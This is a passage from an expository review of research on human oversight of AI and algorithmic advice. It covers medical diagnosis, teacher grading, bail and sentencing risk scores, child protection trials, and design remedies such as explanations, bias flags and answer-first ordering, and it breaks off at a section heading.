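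When the system was wrong, doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. But when all three of their own diagnoses were also wrong, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time and primary-care physicians 14% of the time.

The doctors worked from a single photo and could not ask about symptoms or look at the rash in better light. They also learned the right answer after each case, so they could find out how reliable the system was. Doctors in a clinic may wait weeks for the right answer or never get it.

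### Chest pain

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a much smaller study. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman, both using the same script. The physicians answered four questions about urgency, risk and treatment, and could change each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. The advice was a prepared text for the first two questions, and for the other two the physicians could question the model themselves.

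| | White man | Black woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| Correct answers after advice | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

Accuracy rose by about 18 points for both patients, so GPT-4's help neither widened nor removed the difference between them, which favored the Black woman. An earlier study using the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that their physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or that this kind of bias is inconsistent.

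With 25 physicians per group, the trial could have missed a moderate change. If the physicians' improvement typically varied by one question out of four, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 14 points either way, well above the five-point widening in the skin study. The trial used only one case and changed race and sex together, so it can't separate their effects.

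The trial also did not test whether physicians correct biased advice, because GPT-4's suggestions did not depend on the patient's race or sex. In the audits of language models described earlier, some models gave different advice for otherwise identical patients. The trial shows only that good, equal advice can help doctors about equally in one kind of case, and the skin study shows that it does not always do so.

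### Wrong grades from a colleague or from AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested more directly whether experts correct a mistake. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's work with a grade of 5 out of 10. Some saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2, so the grade was always wrong. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI. A checklist showed which answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out.

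Teachers then gave their own grade. The outcome was the distance between that grade and the fair one, which would be 0 if a teacher fully corrected the mistake and 3 if they left the 5 unchanged.

| Suggested grade | Average distance if from a colleague | Average distance if from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI stayed further from the fair grade. The difference was 0.20 points (14%) in the raw averages and 0.30 points (22%) after adjustment for teachers' characteristics, subject and region. The paper reports the 22% figure. For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference.

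Seeing a wrong grade affected teachers more than whether it was labeled as AI's or a colleague's. Even when a harsh grade came from a colleague, teachers' final grades kept almost half of its error. An audit of excessive trust in AI alone would miss that teachers also relied too much on each other.

Goulas and colleagues did not vary the student's sex, ethnicity or background, so their results don't directly measure bias between groups. The results suggest that if an AI graded one group too harshly, teachers would correct less of that error than if a colleague had made it. This inference may not hold when teachers can see whom the grade affects. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, have registered a trial that comes closer to this question by testing whether AI support changes how students' names affect grades for identical work.

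Experts also miss errors in other kinds of assessment. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that rates teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings that researchers had planted and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives. A similar weakness in hiring would leave uncorrected many of the most damaging errors, in which the system fails to recommend a good candidate.

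### Why the results differ

To test whether people correct the system's mistakes in every group, a study would need advice that favors one group, a known right answer for each case, and participants who make such decisions for a living.

| Study | Advice favored one group | Right answer known | Professionals decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Yes, in one version | Yes | Yes |
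| Kaya and Bogers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Groh and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Goh and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Goulas and colleagues | No, groups not compared | Yes | Yes |

Only the European experiment had all three features. Its paper compares the kinds of people professionals chose, but does not report how often they turned down the better applicant in each group. So there is good evidence that biased advice can change a gap between groups, but little evidence on whether people correct the right errors.

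Expertise seems to help when it concerns the case itself. In the skin study, dermatologists and primary-care physicians used the same images and systems, and only the primary-care physicians' gap clearly grew. General experience appears less useful. In the résumé experiment, people who had hired before were just as susceptible to the biased assistant. The Greek teachers' extra deference to harsh AI grades was clearest among those with higher degrees and those confident with technology, though the differences between subgroups were uncertain. None of these studies could assign expertise at random, so other differences between the people may explain the results.

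Expertise may not explain the contrast between the two hiring experiments. Calculated the same way, the rate of following advice was about 10% for the European professionals and about 80% for the American participants who were given severely biased advice for high-status jobs. But the professionals had money at stake, and their applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, which gave them other grounds for choosing. The Americans were choosing among equally good candidates under time pressure. Any of these differences could account for much of the contrast.

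**Seeing a person's group** is neither necessary nor sufficient for a more balanced result. The Danish recruiters couldn't see gender, yet the people they contacted were more balanced than the system's top recommendations. The European professionals could see exactly how gender affected the grade and had read a warning about it, but they followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. No study hid the group from some participants and showed it to others, so its effect can only be inferred. Showing the group could reduce bias or increase it, because people need to see it both to notice unfair treatment and to apply their own prejudices.

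Only Wilson and colleagues varied the strength of the bias. Participants matched the moderate advice closely but fell about 10 points short of the severe advice for high-status jobs. People may push back when bias becomes extreme, but the shortfall alone is poor evidence that anyone noticed the bias. Participants could instead have ignored the advice about a fifth of the time, however biased it was, and chosen at random in those cases. With severe advice, they would then favor the recommended group in 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90% of lists, which matches the result. This explanation fits the moderate advice less well, since it predicts about 69% and the researchers observed 75%.

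An exploratory result is slightly better evidence that people can recognize some biases. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant barely changed their choices when severely biased advice followed the usual stereotypes, recommending White candidates for high-status jobs and other candidates for low-status ones. When the advice went against those stereotypes, their choices shifted by 49 points on average. People may be more alert to a familiar kind of discrimination than to an equally strong bias they don't expect.

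**Room for independent search** may matter most in hiring, because a recruiter can't choose a candidate they never see. Participants in the two hiring experiments could choose only from the candidates they were shown, while the Danish recruiters could search the whole database. In the jobs where they checked the recommendations, the ratio was 0.79 for people they contacted from the list and 0.88 for those they found themselves. Both figures come from the same jobs, so differences between jobs can't explain this contrast, though they might explain the gain from checking the list. The doctors in the skin study also worked independently at first, giving their own diagnoses before seeing the system's, but the primary-care physicians' gap still widened. Independent search helps only to the extent that people know what to look for. A portal like Jobindex could measure how much it helps in recruiting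 by randomly choosing which jobs come with recommendations and comparing the final lists.

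## What judges and child protection workers do with risk scores

Courts and child protection agencies have used risk scores long enough for researchers to measure what happened to the people involved. In the courts, scores changed decisions but rarely made them more accurate, and in Kentucky a racial gap grew. In child protection, two randomized trials found that children did better when staff could see a score, and neither found wider racial gaps. However, some studies compare staff who have a score with staff who don't, while others compare people's overrides with what the algorithm would have decided alone.

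### Kentucky: a recommendation added to an existing score

In June 2011 Kentucky began giving bail judges recommendations without changing how it calculated risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score.

The state's pretrial agency had built the score itself. A court employee answered 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had another case pending, and added up the points to get a score from 0 to 24. The employee then phoned a judge, who could hear whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the exact score. The judge set bail within a few minutes.

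The new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation just by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The legislature wanted judges to be much more lenient. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing defendants without money bail in only 32% of all cases. A threshold that matched this practice would have been 4 points instead of 14.

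After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from 31%. It did not rise in the same way among high-risk defendants. To isolate the recommendation, Albright looked at people close to the threshold:

1. **After the law**, defendants just below 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above. Some of this difference came from the "high risk" label itself, and some from the greater number of past felony convictions above the threshold.
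2. **Before the law**, when the label and the convictions differed in the same way but nobody made a recommendation, the difference was 6.5 points.
3. **The increase** was therefore 6.2 points. Only 16% of people with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so this is a rise of about 40%.
4. **A correction** is necessary because judges had to consider the risk level after the law but not before it. At the threshold between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides, the difference was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. This suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. With this correction, the recommendation's own effect was between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%.

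People accused of a misdemeanor who had no risk factors at all provide a simpler test, because judges learned nothing new about them from the words "low risk". Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Cover against blame

According to Albright, a recommendation that adds no information about the defendant can still influence a judge by making a visible mistake less damaging to the judge. The public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone without money bail and that person commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge keeps someone in jail who would have stayed out of trouble.

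Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court or committing a crime. If the judge counts the blame for that as a loss of 10, the expected loss from release without money bail is 0.2 × 10 = 2. With money bail, the defendant has a 50% chance of being unable to pay and staying in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 3, so the expected loss is 1.5 and the judge sets money bail. Now suppose a recommendation shifts some of the blame to the legislature, reducing the judge's loss from 10 to 6. The expected loss from release without money bail falls to 1.2, so the judge chooses it, even though the estimated risk is still 20%.

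Risk scores can protect decision-makers from blame. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". But ignoring a warning can leave someone more exposed. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man given low bail later killed people, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

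The Kentucky data show that new information can't be the whole explanation, but they don't prove that judges feared blame. The same pattern would appear if judges thought the legislature had the right to decide how much risk was acceptable, or if they found it easier to agree with the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it.

The effect on release from jail may also have been smaller than the effect on bail. According to American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose four points, from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance with the recommendations would have raised it by 37 points. The change was probably small partly because some defendants who avoided money bail after the law would otherwise have paid it and gone home.

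### The same recommendation and a wider racial gap

An earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2024), also compared Black and White defendants. Before the law took effect, judges granted release without money bail to about 30% of Black and 31% of White defendants at low or moderate risk. The law raised the rate by 9.4 percentage points for Black defendants and 17.5 points for White defendants. This racial gap appeared even between defendants with identical scores.

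Black defendants had higher scores on average, so a court that followed every recommendation would also have produced a 3.3-point gap. The actual gap among all defendants after the law was 9.3 points.

Most of the unequal effect came from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the law, the gap in its effect on Black and White defendants shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a higher share of Black defendants on their lists followed the recommendation less, and their response was about 4 points weaker for every 10-percentage-point increase in that share.

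A statewide gap like this can appear even if no judge treats defendants differently by race, as with the employer that hired men and women at the same rate in each job. In that case, auditing any single judge would reveal no gap.

It is unclear why judges in these counties were less responsive. They might have felt the recommendation gave them less political protection, or they might have differed from other judges in experience or in how often the people they released had reoffended. Albright left the racial analysis out of the 2025 version, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

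### Virginia: judges with other aims

In the early 2000s Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, mainly drug offenses, theft and fraud. The state wanted judges to divert low-risk offenders from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but that the incarceration rate did not detectably fall and public safety did not detectably improve.

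In a 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac describe two ways of estimating causal effects. One was to compare people just on either side of the score threshold, who were similar except for the recommendation. Those who just qualified for an alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people for whom the guidelines recommended one.

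The comparison at the threshold can't show whether the policy worked overall, because judges might have become harsher toward everyone else. Stevenson and Doleac therefore compared people eligible for a score with people convicted of other felonies, before and after the change. Judges had shortened sentences for people with low scores and lengthened them for people with high scores, and total sentence length hardly changed.

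In Stevenson and Doleac's (2023) *Online Appendix*, the estimated share of people with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. With six or eight years of data, the rise was about 1 point and statistically significant. If the score had helped judges choose the right people to lock up, reoffending should have fallen.

One reason is that judges did not want to follow the score for young people. Age is a strong predictor of crime, so defendants under 23 got high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. At the same score and guideline sentence, young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older ones. The 2019 version estimates that the score still raised young people's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had fully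 complied.

These overrides look like errors only if the aim is to prevent as much crime as possible. A judge who spares a 20-year-old may know the risk is high but think someone that young is less to blame. The 2018 simulation of New York bail has a similar problem, because it treated judges' departures from the model as poor predictions when some may have been deliberate.

The score also predicted risk only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Stevenson and Doleac's machine learning model used many more inputs, including race, and reached only 0.59. Everyone in the sample had committed a fairly minor offense, so there were few obvious differences in risk to detect.

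Black defendants received sentences 12% to 15% longer than other defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. But judges had already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before courts began using the score, and the study found no significant statewide change in the racial gap. The estimate from six years of data is imprecise, showing a relative increase of about 6% in Black defendants' sentences, give or take about 8 percentage points. The 2019 version also found that the gap grew in the courts that responded most to the score, but the published abstract does not include this result.

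Virginia's experience also hints that scores protect judges from blame. For sex offenses, a high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence, and a low score changed nothing. This could be expected to lengthen sentences, but incarceration and average sentences fell after the state introduced the policy. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have. A low score may therefore have made leniency safer for judges. It may also have persuaded them that these defendants were less dangerous than they had thought, although the tool only ranked people and gave no probability of reoffending.

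Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a more recent study with more favorable results. The researcher, Ho, found that following AI recommendations reduced both incarceration and reoffending. The recommendations also narrowed the gap between men's and women's sentences, but racial bias persisted. These results are compatible with the finding that introducing a tool changes little overall, because they concern cases in which judges followed the advice, and judges often don't.

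### Most overrides do worse than the algorithm

The evidence from Kentucky and Virginia shows how judges' decisions changed when they received a score or recommendation, but not whether a particular judge's overrides were any good. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied that question in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using a large mid-Atlantic city whose judges see a score and a recommendation to release or detain.

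A lenient judge will have more released defendants who miss court or commit crimes, even if that judge assesses risk well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70% of defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or are arrested again. If that rate would have been 15% had the 70% with the lowest risk scores been released instead, the judge's overrides added 3 percentage points to it.

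Because of selective labels, the data contain no outcomes for defendants whom the judge detained but the algorithm would have released. The researchers estimated those outcomes from the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges, as in the New York bail research described earlier.

On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had made overrides at random with the same release rate.

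In the journal version, Angelova and colleagues report that the remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges overrode it about as often as the other 90% did, for similar defendants and at similar scores. They were also similar in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. Court records were consistent with these answers. The weaker judges gave too much importance to an out-of-state address, set money bail more often, and became harsher toward low-risk defendants after another released defendant was arrested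 for a serious violent crime. The better judges more often ordered treatment or counseling.

The evidence on what better judges do is only suggestive, because the study did not assign judges different ways of deciding. The main result also depends on what counts as a mistake. The law here tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so leniency toward defendants because they are young would count as a mistake. The results were similar across ages and types of charge, so such leniency is less likely to explain the judges' poor performance.

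### A randomized trial with one judge

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides the cleanest evidence on whether a score improves a judge's decisions, because the cases that came with a score were chosen at random. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. This is the points table from the worked example at the start.

Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2025 that the judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not change the judge's error rate, so its good and bad effects roughly canceled out.

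The researchers also used the trial to calculate a range for how well the tool would have done alone. It did worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have committed a crime. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

The Wisconsin result seems to contradict the finding that 90% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm. Part of the explanation may be that the Wisconsin trial covered only one judge, who could be a good one. The two studies also measure different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed to test how well the algorithm ranks people, while the Wisconsin comparison tests the recommendation as the county uses it, including its threshold.

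An invented example shows how much this matters. Of 100 defendants, 20 would commit a crime if released.

| Who decides | People given cash bail | False positives | False negatives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, at its own threshold | 50 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Judge | 25 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Tool, at the judge's rate | 25 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A tool could rank everyone perfectly by risk and its recommendations could still produce twice as many errors as the judge's decisions, if the threshold for a harsh recommendation is too low. In Wisconsin, the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions when the two disagreed. A county in that position could learn more by moving the threshold than by asking its judge to follow the tool.

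The results come from interim data and do not show what other judges would do. They also cover only some harms. Unnecessary cash bail counts as a false positive whether the person pays within an hour or loses a job after weeks in jail.

### A randomized trial in child protection

The results are better in child protection. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a trial with 4,681 observations in a Colorado county. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect there, a team of about six social workers usually meets the next weekday morning. One person looks up the family's records while another takes notes, and the team decides within minutes whether to send an investigator. It sends one for about 30% of reports.

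The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of being removed from home within two years. Teams could open the tool only for a randomly chosen subset of families. Using it was optional, and it did not recommend a decision. Teams consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

The researchers linked the reports to statewide hospital records. Access to the tool reduced hospitalizations for injury by 6 percentage points, or 29%, from roughly 21% to 15%. The teams investigated about as many families as before.

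Black, Hispanic and low-income children and girls suffered more harm than other children when teams worked without the tool, and these differences were half as large when teams had it. Black children had also been far more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar risk factors. Teams with the tool investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, and the researchers detected no resulting increase in harm.

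Teams with the tool were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children than before, so the gains did not come from following the score. Their notes show that they paid more attention to the new allegation, to which adult had custody and to every child in the report. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarized the family's history and left the team more time to think about everything else. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, which fits that explanation.

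Grimon and Mills also estimated the best the algorithm could have done alone. Teams using the tool appeared to protect children at least as well, but the estimate was imprecise. The difference in equality was clearer, since the algorithm alone would have made investigations of Hispanic and low-income families more unequal. Human judgment kept that gap smaller than the algorithm alone would have, unlike in most of the bail overrides.

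The health effect is large enough to warrant some caution. If the tool worked only by changing which families received a visit, about one in five visits would have had to prevent a hospitalization (6 prevented per 100 children, with 30 visits), which is a lot to expect. The tool may also have helped in other ways, such as through the follow-up steps that teams write down, but a second trial with hospital data would be valuable.

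Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the tool, and the trial was part of a research program that Vaithianathan helped lead. Grimon and Mills work elsewhere, registered the trial in advance and took their main outcome from hospital data, all of which reduce the risk of bias in the tool's favor. The workers had helped design the tool and welcomed it, so an agency that buys software its staff dislike may get different results.

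Hospital records also miss harm that never leads to a hospital visit, including much neglect. They do not include the distress that an investigation can cause an innocent family. The score is trained to predict removal from home, which the agency itself decided in past cases, so it may reproduce earlier bias even when its users make good decisions.

### Northampton and Allegheny counties

A second trial found benefits through a different mechanism. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomized access to a risk score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When access was granted, supervisors saw the score alongside the usual records as they decided which cases needed closer scrutiny.

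In this trial, the score led to more high-scoring children going into foster care or receiving services, while little changed for children with lower scores. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

Later reports are a weaker measure of safety than injuries, because they depend on someone noticing and calling. Some of the fall in reports could also come from the placements themselves, whether or not each was necessary, because people may report parents less often once the child no longer lives with them. Foster care is a serious step, so a fuller assessment would also need to show how the children fared there.

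Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used an earlier tool of the same kind as Colorado's. Because of a software fault, the tool miscalculated some inputs, and the staff who screened calls sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the scores that workers saw with the correct ones and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had no warning of the fault, so they must have drawn on other information, such as what the caller said or the records on their screens.

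Child protection workers only partly corrected the errors in risk scores, and judges may be worse at correcting such errors. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, in which arithmetic mistakes made some recommended sentences too long or too short and changed the sentences that judges imposed.

Two other studies, including a 2024 study of Allegheny by Rittenhouse and colleagues, compared decisions before and after agencies adopted child protection tools. Grimon and Mills report that both found smaller racial disparities in what agencies did to families, but less clear results for children's welfare. Before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than a trial, but these found effects in the same direction as the two trials.

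### Why child protection looks different

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say what produced the better results.

| Place | What people received | Who decided | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | A recommendation, added to a risk level | A judge, by phone | Before the law, and high-risk cases |
| Virginia | A score tied to a recommendation | A judge | Before the score, and ineligible cases |
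| Mid-Atlantic city | A score and a recommendation | A judge | The algorithm alone |
| Dane County | Scores and a recommendation | One judge | Random cases without them, and the algorithm alone |
| Colorado county | A score | A team | Random cases without it |
| Northampton County | A score | Supervisors | Random cases without it |

The best-supported explanation for how people improve on risk scores is that they use information the system lacks. The best bail judges seem to beat the algorithm this way, and the Allegheny workers used such information to resist wrong scores. The Colorado teams discussed it more once they had the tool. But the weaker bail judges also saw facts that the algorithm did not and made worse decisions with them, so skill in using extra information seems to matter more than access to it.

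A related possibility is that the tools saved people different amounts of work. In Colorado, a worker had to piece together a family's history from several sources, and the score combined that information in advance. A judge can read the nine facts behind the Wisconsin scores in a moment, so a summary saves less work. The Colorado notes fit this explanation, but no study compared a tool that saves time with one that doesn't.

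Team discussion might help people catch one another's mistakes. In the Colorado trial, teams made the decisions both with and without the tool, so the trial measured the tool's effect on teams but can't show whether team discussion made the tool more useful. In Northampton, supervisors received the score and outcomes still improved, which suggests that a six-person team isn't essential.

Voluntary use doesn't distinguish courts from child protection very well either, because judges in all four court studies could reject the advice and often did. Colorado's child protection teams could also choose whether to open the tool at all, so they may have used it where they expected it to help. Testing this would require a trial in which some teams must look at the score and others are free to choose.

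The difference between a score and a recommendation fits the pattern in the table, since both child protection trials used only a score. Kentucky is the only place where a recommendation was added while the score stayed the same, and it shows that a recommendation has an effect on decisions beyond that of the score. However, Albright measured whether judges became more lenient, not whether their decisions became more accurate, so the result doesn't show that recommendations make decisions worse. An agency that trusts its threshold might want recommendations to have this influence. Albright cites a study of US immigration detention in which release rates halved after the agency removed recommendations to release people, although its risk predictions changed at the same time.

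Fear of blame probably affects social workers at least as much as judges, because a child's death can lead to a public inquiry. If Colorado's teams had mainly wanted to protect themselves, they would probably have investigated more high-scoring children, since ignoring a high score would look terrible if the child later came to harm. They did not, which is some evidence against defensive use of the tool there. Northampton's supervisors did intervene more often with high-scoring children, but this is harder to interpret, because they could have been responding to real danger or to fear of being blamed for ignoring a high score.

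## Which designs and rules make human oversight work better

People can respond differently to the same risk information depending on how they receive it, as Kentucky's judges did when a recommendation accompanied the old score. An agency can therefore try to improve oversight by changing what staff see, when they see it, or what the rules require of them. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, but most trials measured whether decisions became more accurate, not whether gaps between groups narrowed.

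### Explaining the reasons for a recommendation

An explanation shows which facts led to a recommendation. The hope is that people will notice when a system has relied on something irrelevant and disregard its advice.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested this on hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

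Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not reverse the drop. Yet the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations clearly showed the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

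A clinician who sees such a clue still has to recognize it as irrelevant and then find the right diagnosis without the AI's help. Knowing what a system relied on also made little difference to the professionals in the European hiring and lending experiment.

Explanations may add little to a good model's predictions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance.

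### Showing people the system's bias

A screen can display a warning that the system tends to favor one group, instead of explaining each recommendation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 members of the US public, who decided whether to grant parole. The researchers adapted the COMPAS records so that criminal histories and reoffending rates were the same for Black and White candidates and for men and women.

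Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI advice, and 32 with AI advice and a chart supposedly showing the AI's ethnic bias. The order of the three conditions varied. The AI was not real, and its advice was right exactly half the time. A random number generator produced the charts, so they had no connection to the advice.

The researchers calculated how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and White candidates, ignoring the direction of the difference, and averaged these gaps. The last column below shows roughly the average gap to expect from people with no bias who, like these participants, are right 60% of the time.

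| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap by race | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| With AI advice | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| With AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Chance has such a large effect because each person judged only four Black and four White candidates when deciding alone. Getting three right in one group and two in the other produces a 25-point gap. Gaps in opposite directions would cancel out in an ordinary average, but not in one that ignores direction. Four times as many decisions cut the expected gap in half, even if nobody's behavior changes.

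The chance figures assume that every decision was equally difficult. Some profiles were surely easier than others, which would lower all three figures, but the figures would still fall as the number of decisions rose. The design of the experiment could therefore account for most of the reported improvement.

Daish and colleagues considered this problem and state that a simulation with artificial data, run before the experiment, found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions. They describe the simulation only briefly, without figures or assumptions, and its result is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. A more convincing check would draw eight comparable decisions per person from each condition and recalculate the gaps.

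They also report that the average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%, although overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The 45% is suspicious because half of the candidates reoffended and 60% of the decisions made without AI were right, which means that more than half of all those denials must have been correct. People who denied parole only once or twice, or never, probably pulled the average down.

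The experiment therefore does not establish whether showing bias helps. The charts lowered participants' rating of how easy the tool was to use from 73 to 65 out of 100. A better test would use a system with a real bias, so that people who understood the chart would have something to correct.

### Flags instead of instructions

There is better evidence that the wording of advice affects a gap between groups. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians to respond to eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, but were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a call summary described the man as Black or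 White, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

Some participants received no advice. The rest received advice from a language model, either a fair one or one trained to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction to call for police or medical help, or a flag that marked some calls as carrying a risk of violence.

The table gives the odds of calling the police for one group divided by the odds for the other, so 1 means no gap.

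| Advice | Clinicians: Black vs. White men | Clinicians: Muslim vs. other men | Non-experts: Black vs. White men | Non-experts: Muslim vs. other men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased instructions | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased flags | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

If clinicians called the police on 30% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 40% of Black men. Only the gaps in the middle row were statistically significant. The advantage of flags over instructions is clear for religion but less certain for race, because the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 among clinicians could easily be due to chance.

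Flags seem to have prevented a gap mainly because people paid little attention to them. An instruction from the biased model to call the police nearly tripled clinicians' odds of calling, while a biased flag had no detectable effect. Adam and colleagues argue that flags left room for judgment, because clinicians responded to flags from the fair model. But the evidence that clinicians responded differently to fair and biased flags is borderline.

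Replacing instructions with flags also weakens good advice. An instruction from the fair model multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, while a flag from the same model multiplied them by 1.57. A hospital that has tested its system thoroughly might prefer instructions, while one that suspects bias should choose flags. The experiment can't show which choice leads to better decisions overall, because it compared groups of callers and did not measure whether calling the police was right.

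### Who assesses the case first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. One proposed remedy is to have them judge the case before they see any advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a 2026 trial that compared this approach with showing the AI's analysis first. In the trial, 70 US doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that also summarized where its analysis differed from the doctor's.

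Doctors scored 75% on average with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered first and then revised their answers with the AI's help, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did about 9 points better. The AI alone averaged 87%, so doctors had more to gain from following its advice than from following a weaker system's. These results don't support a general rule that people should answer first.

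Asking the doctor first also caused anchoring in the AI. The AI was told to analyze the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but those answers were already in the text it received. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen a doctor's answers. An AI that leans toward the doctor's view is less likely to correct it, including when the doctor underestimates how ill patients in one group are. Software could avoid this by withholding the doctor's answers until the AI has finished its own analysis.

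*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies. Clinicians performed better when they considered AI output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. These results concern performance, not gaps between groups. In the skin disease study, the gap still widened among primary-care physicians even though they answered first.

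### Prompts to think and signs of uncertainty

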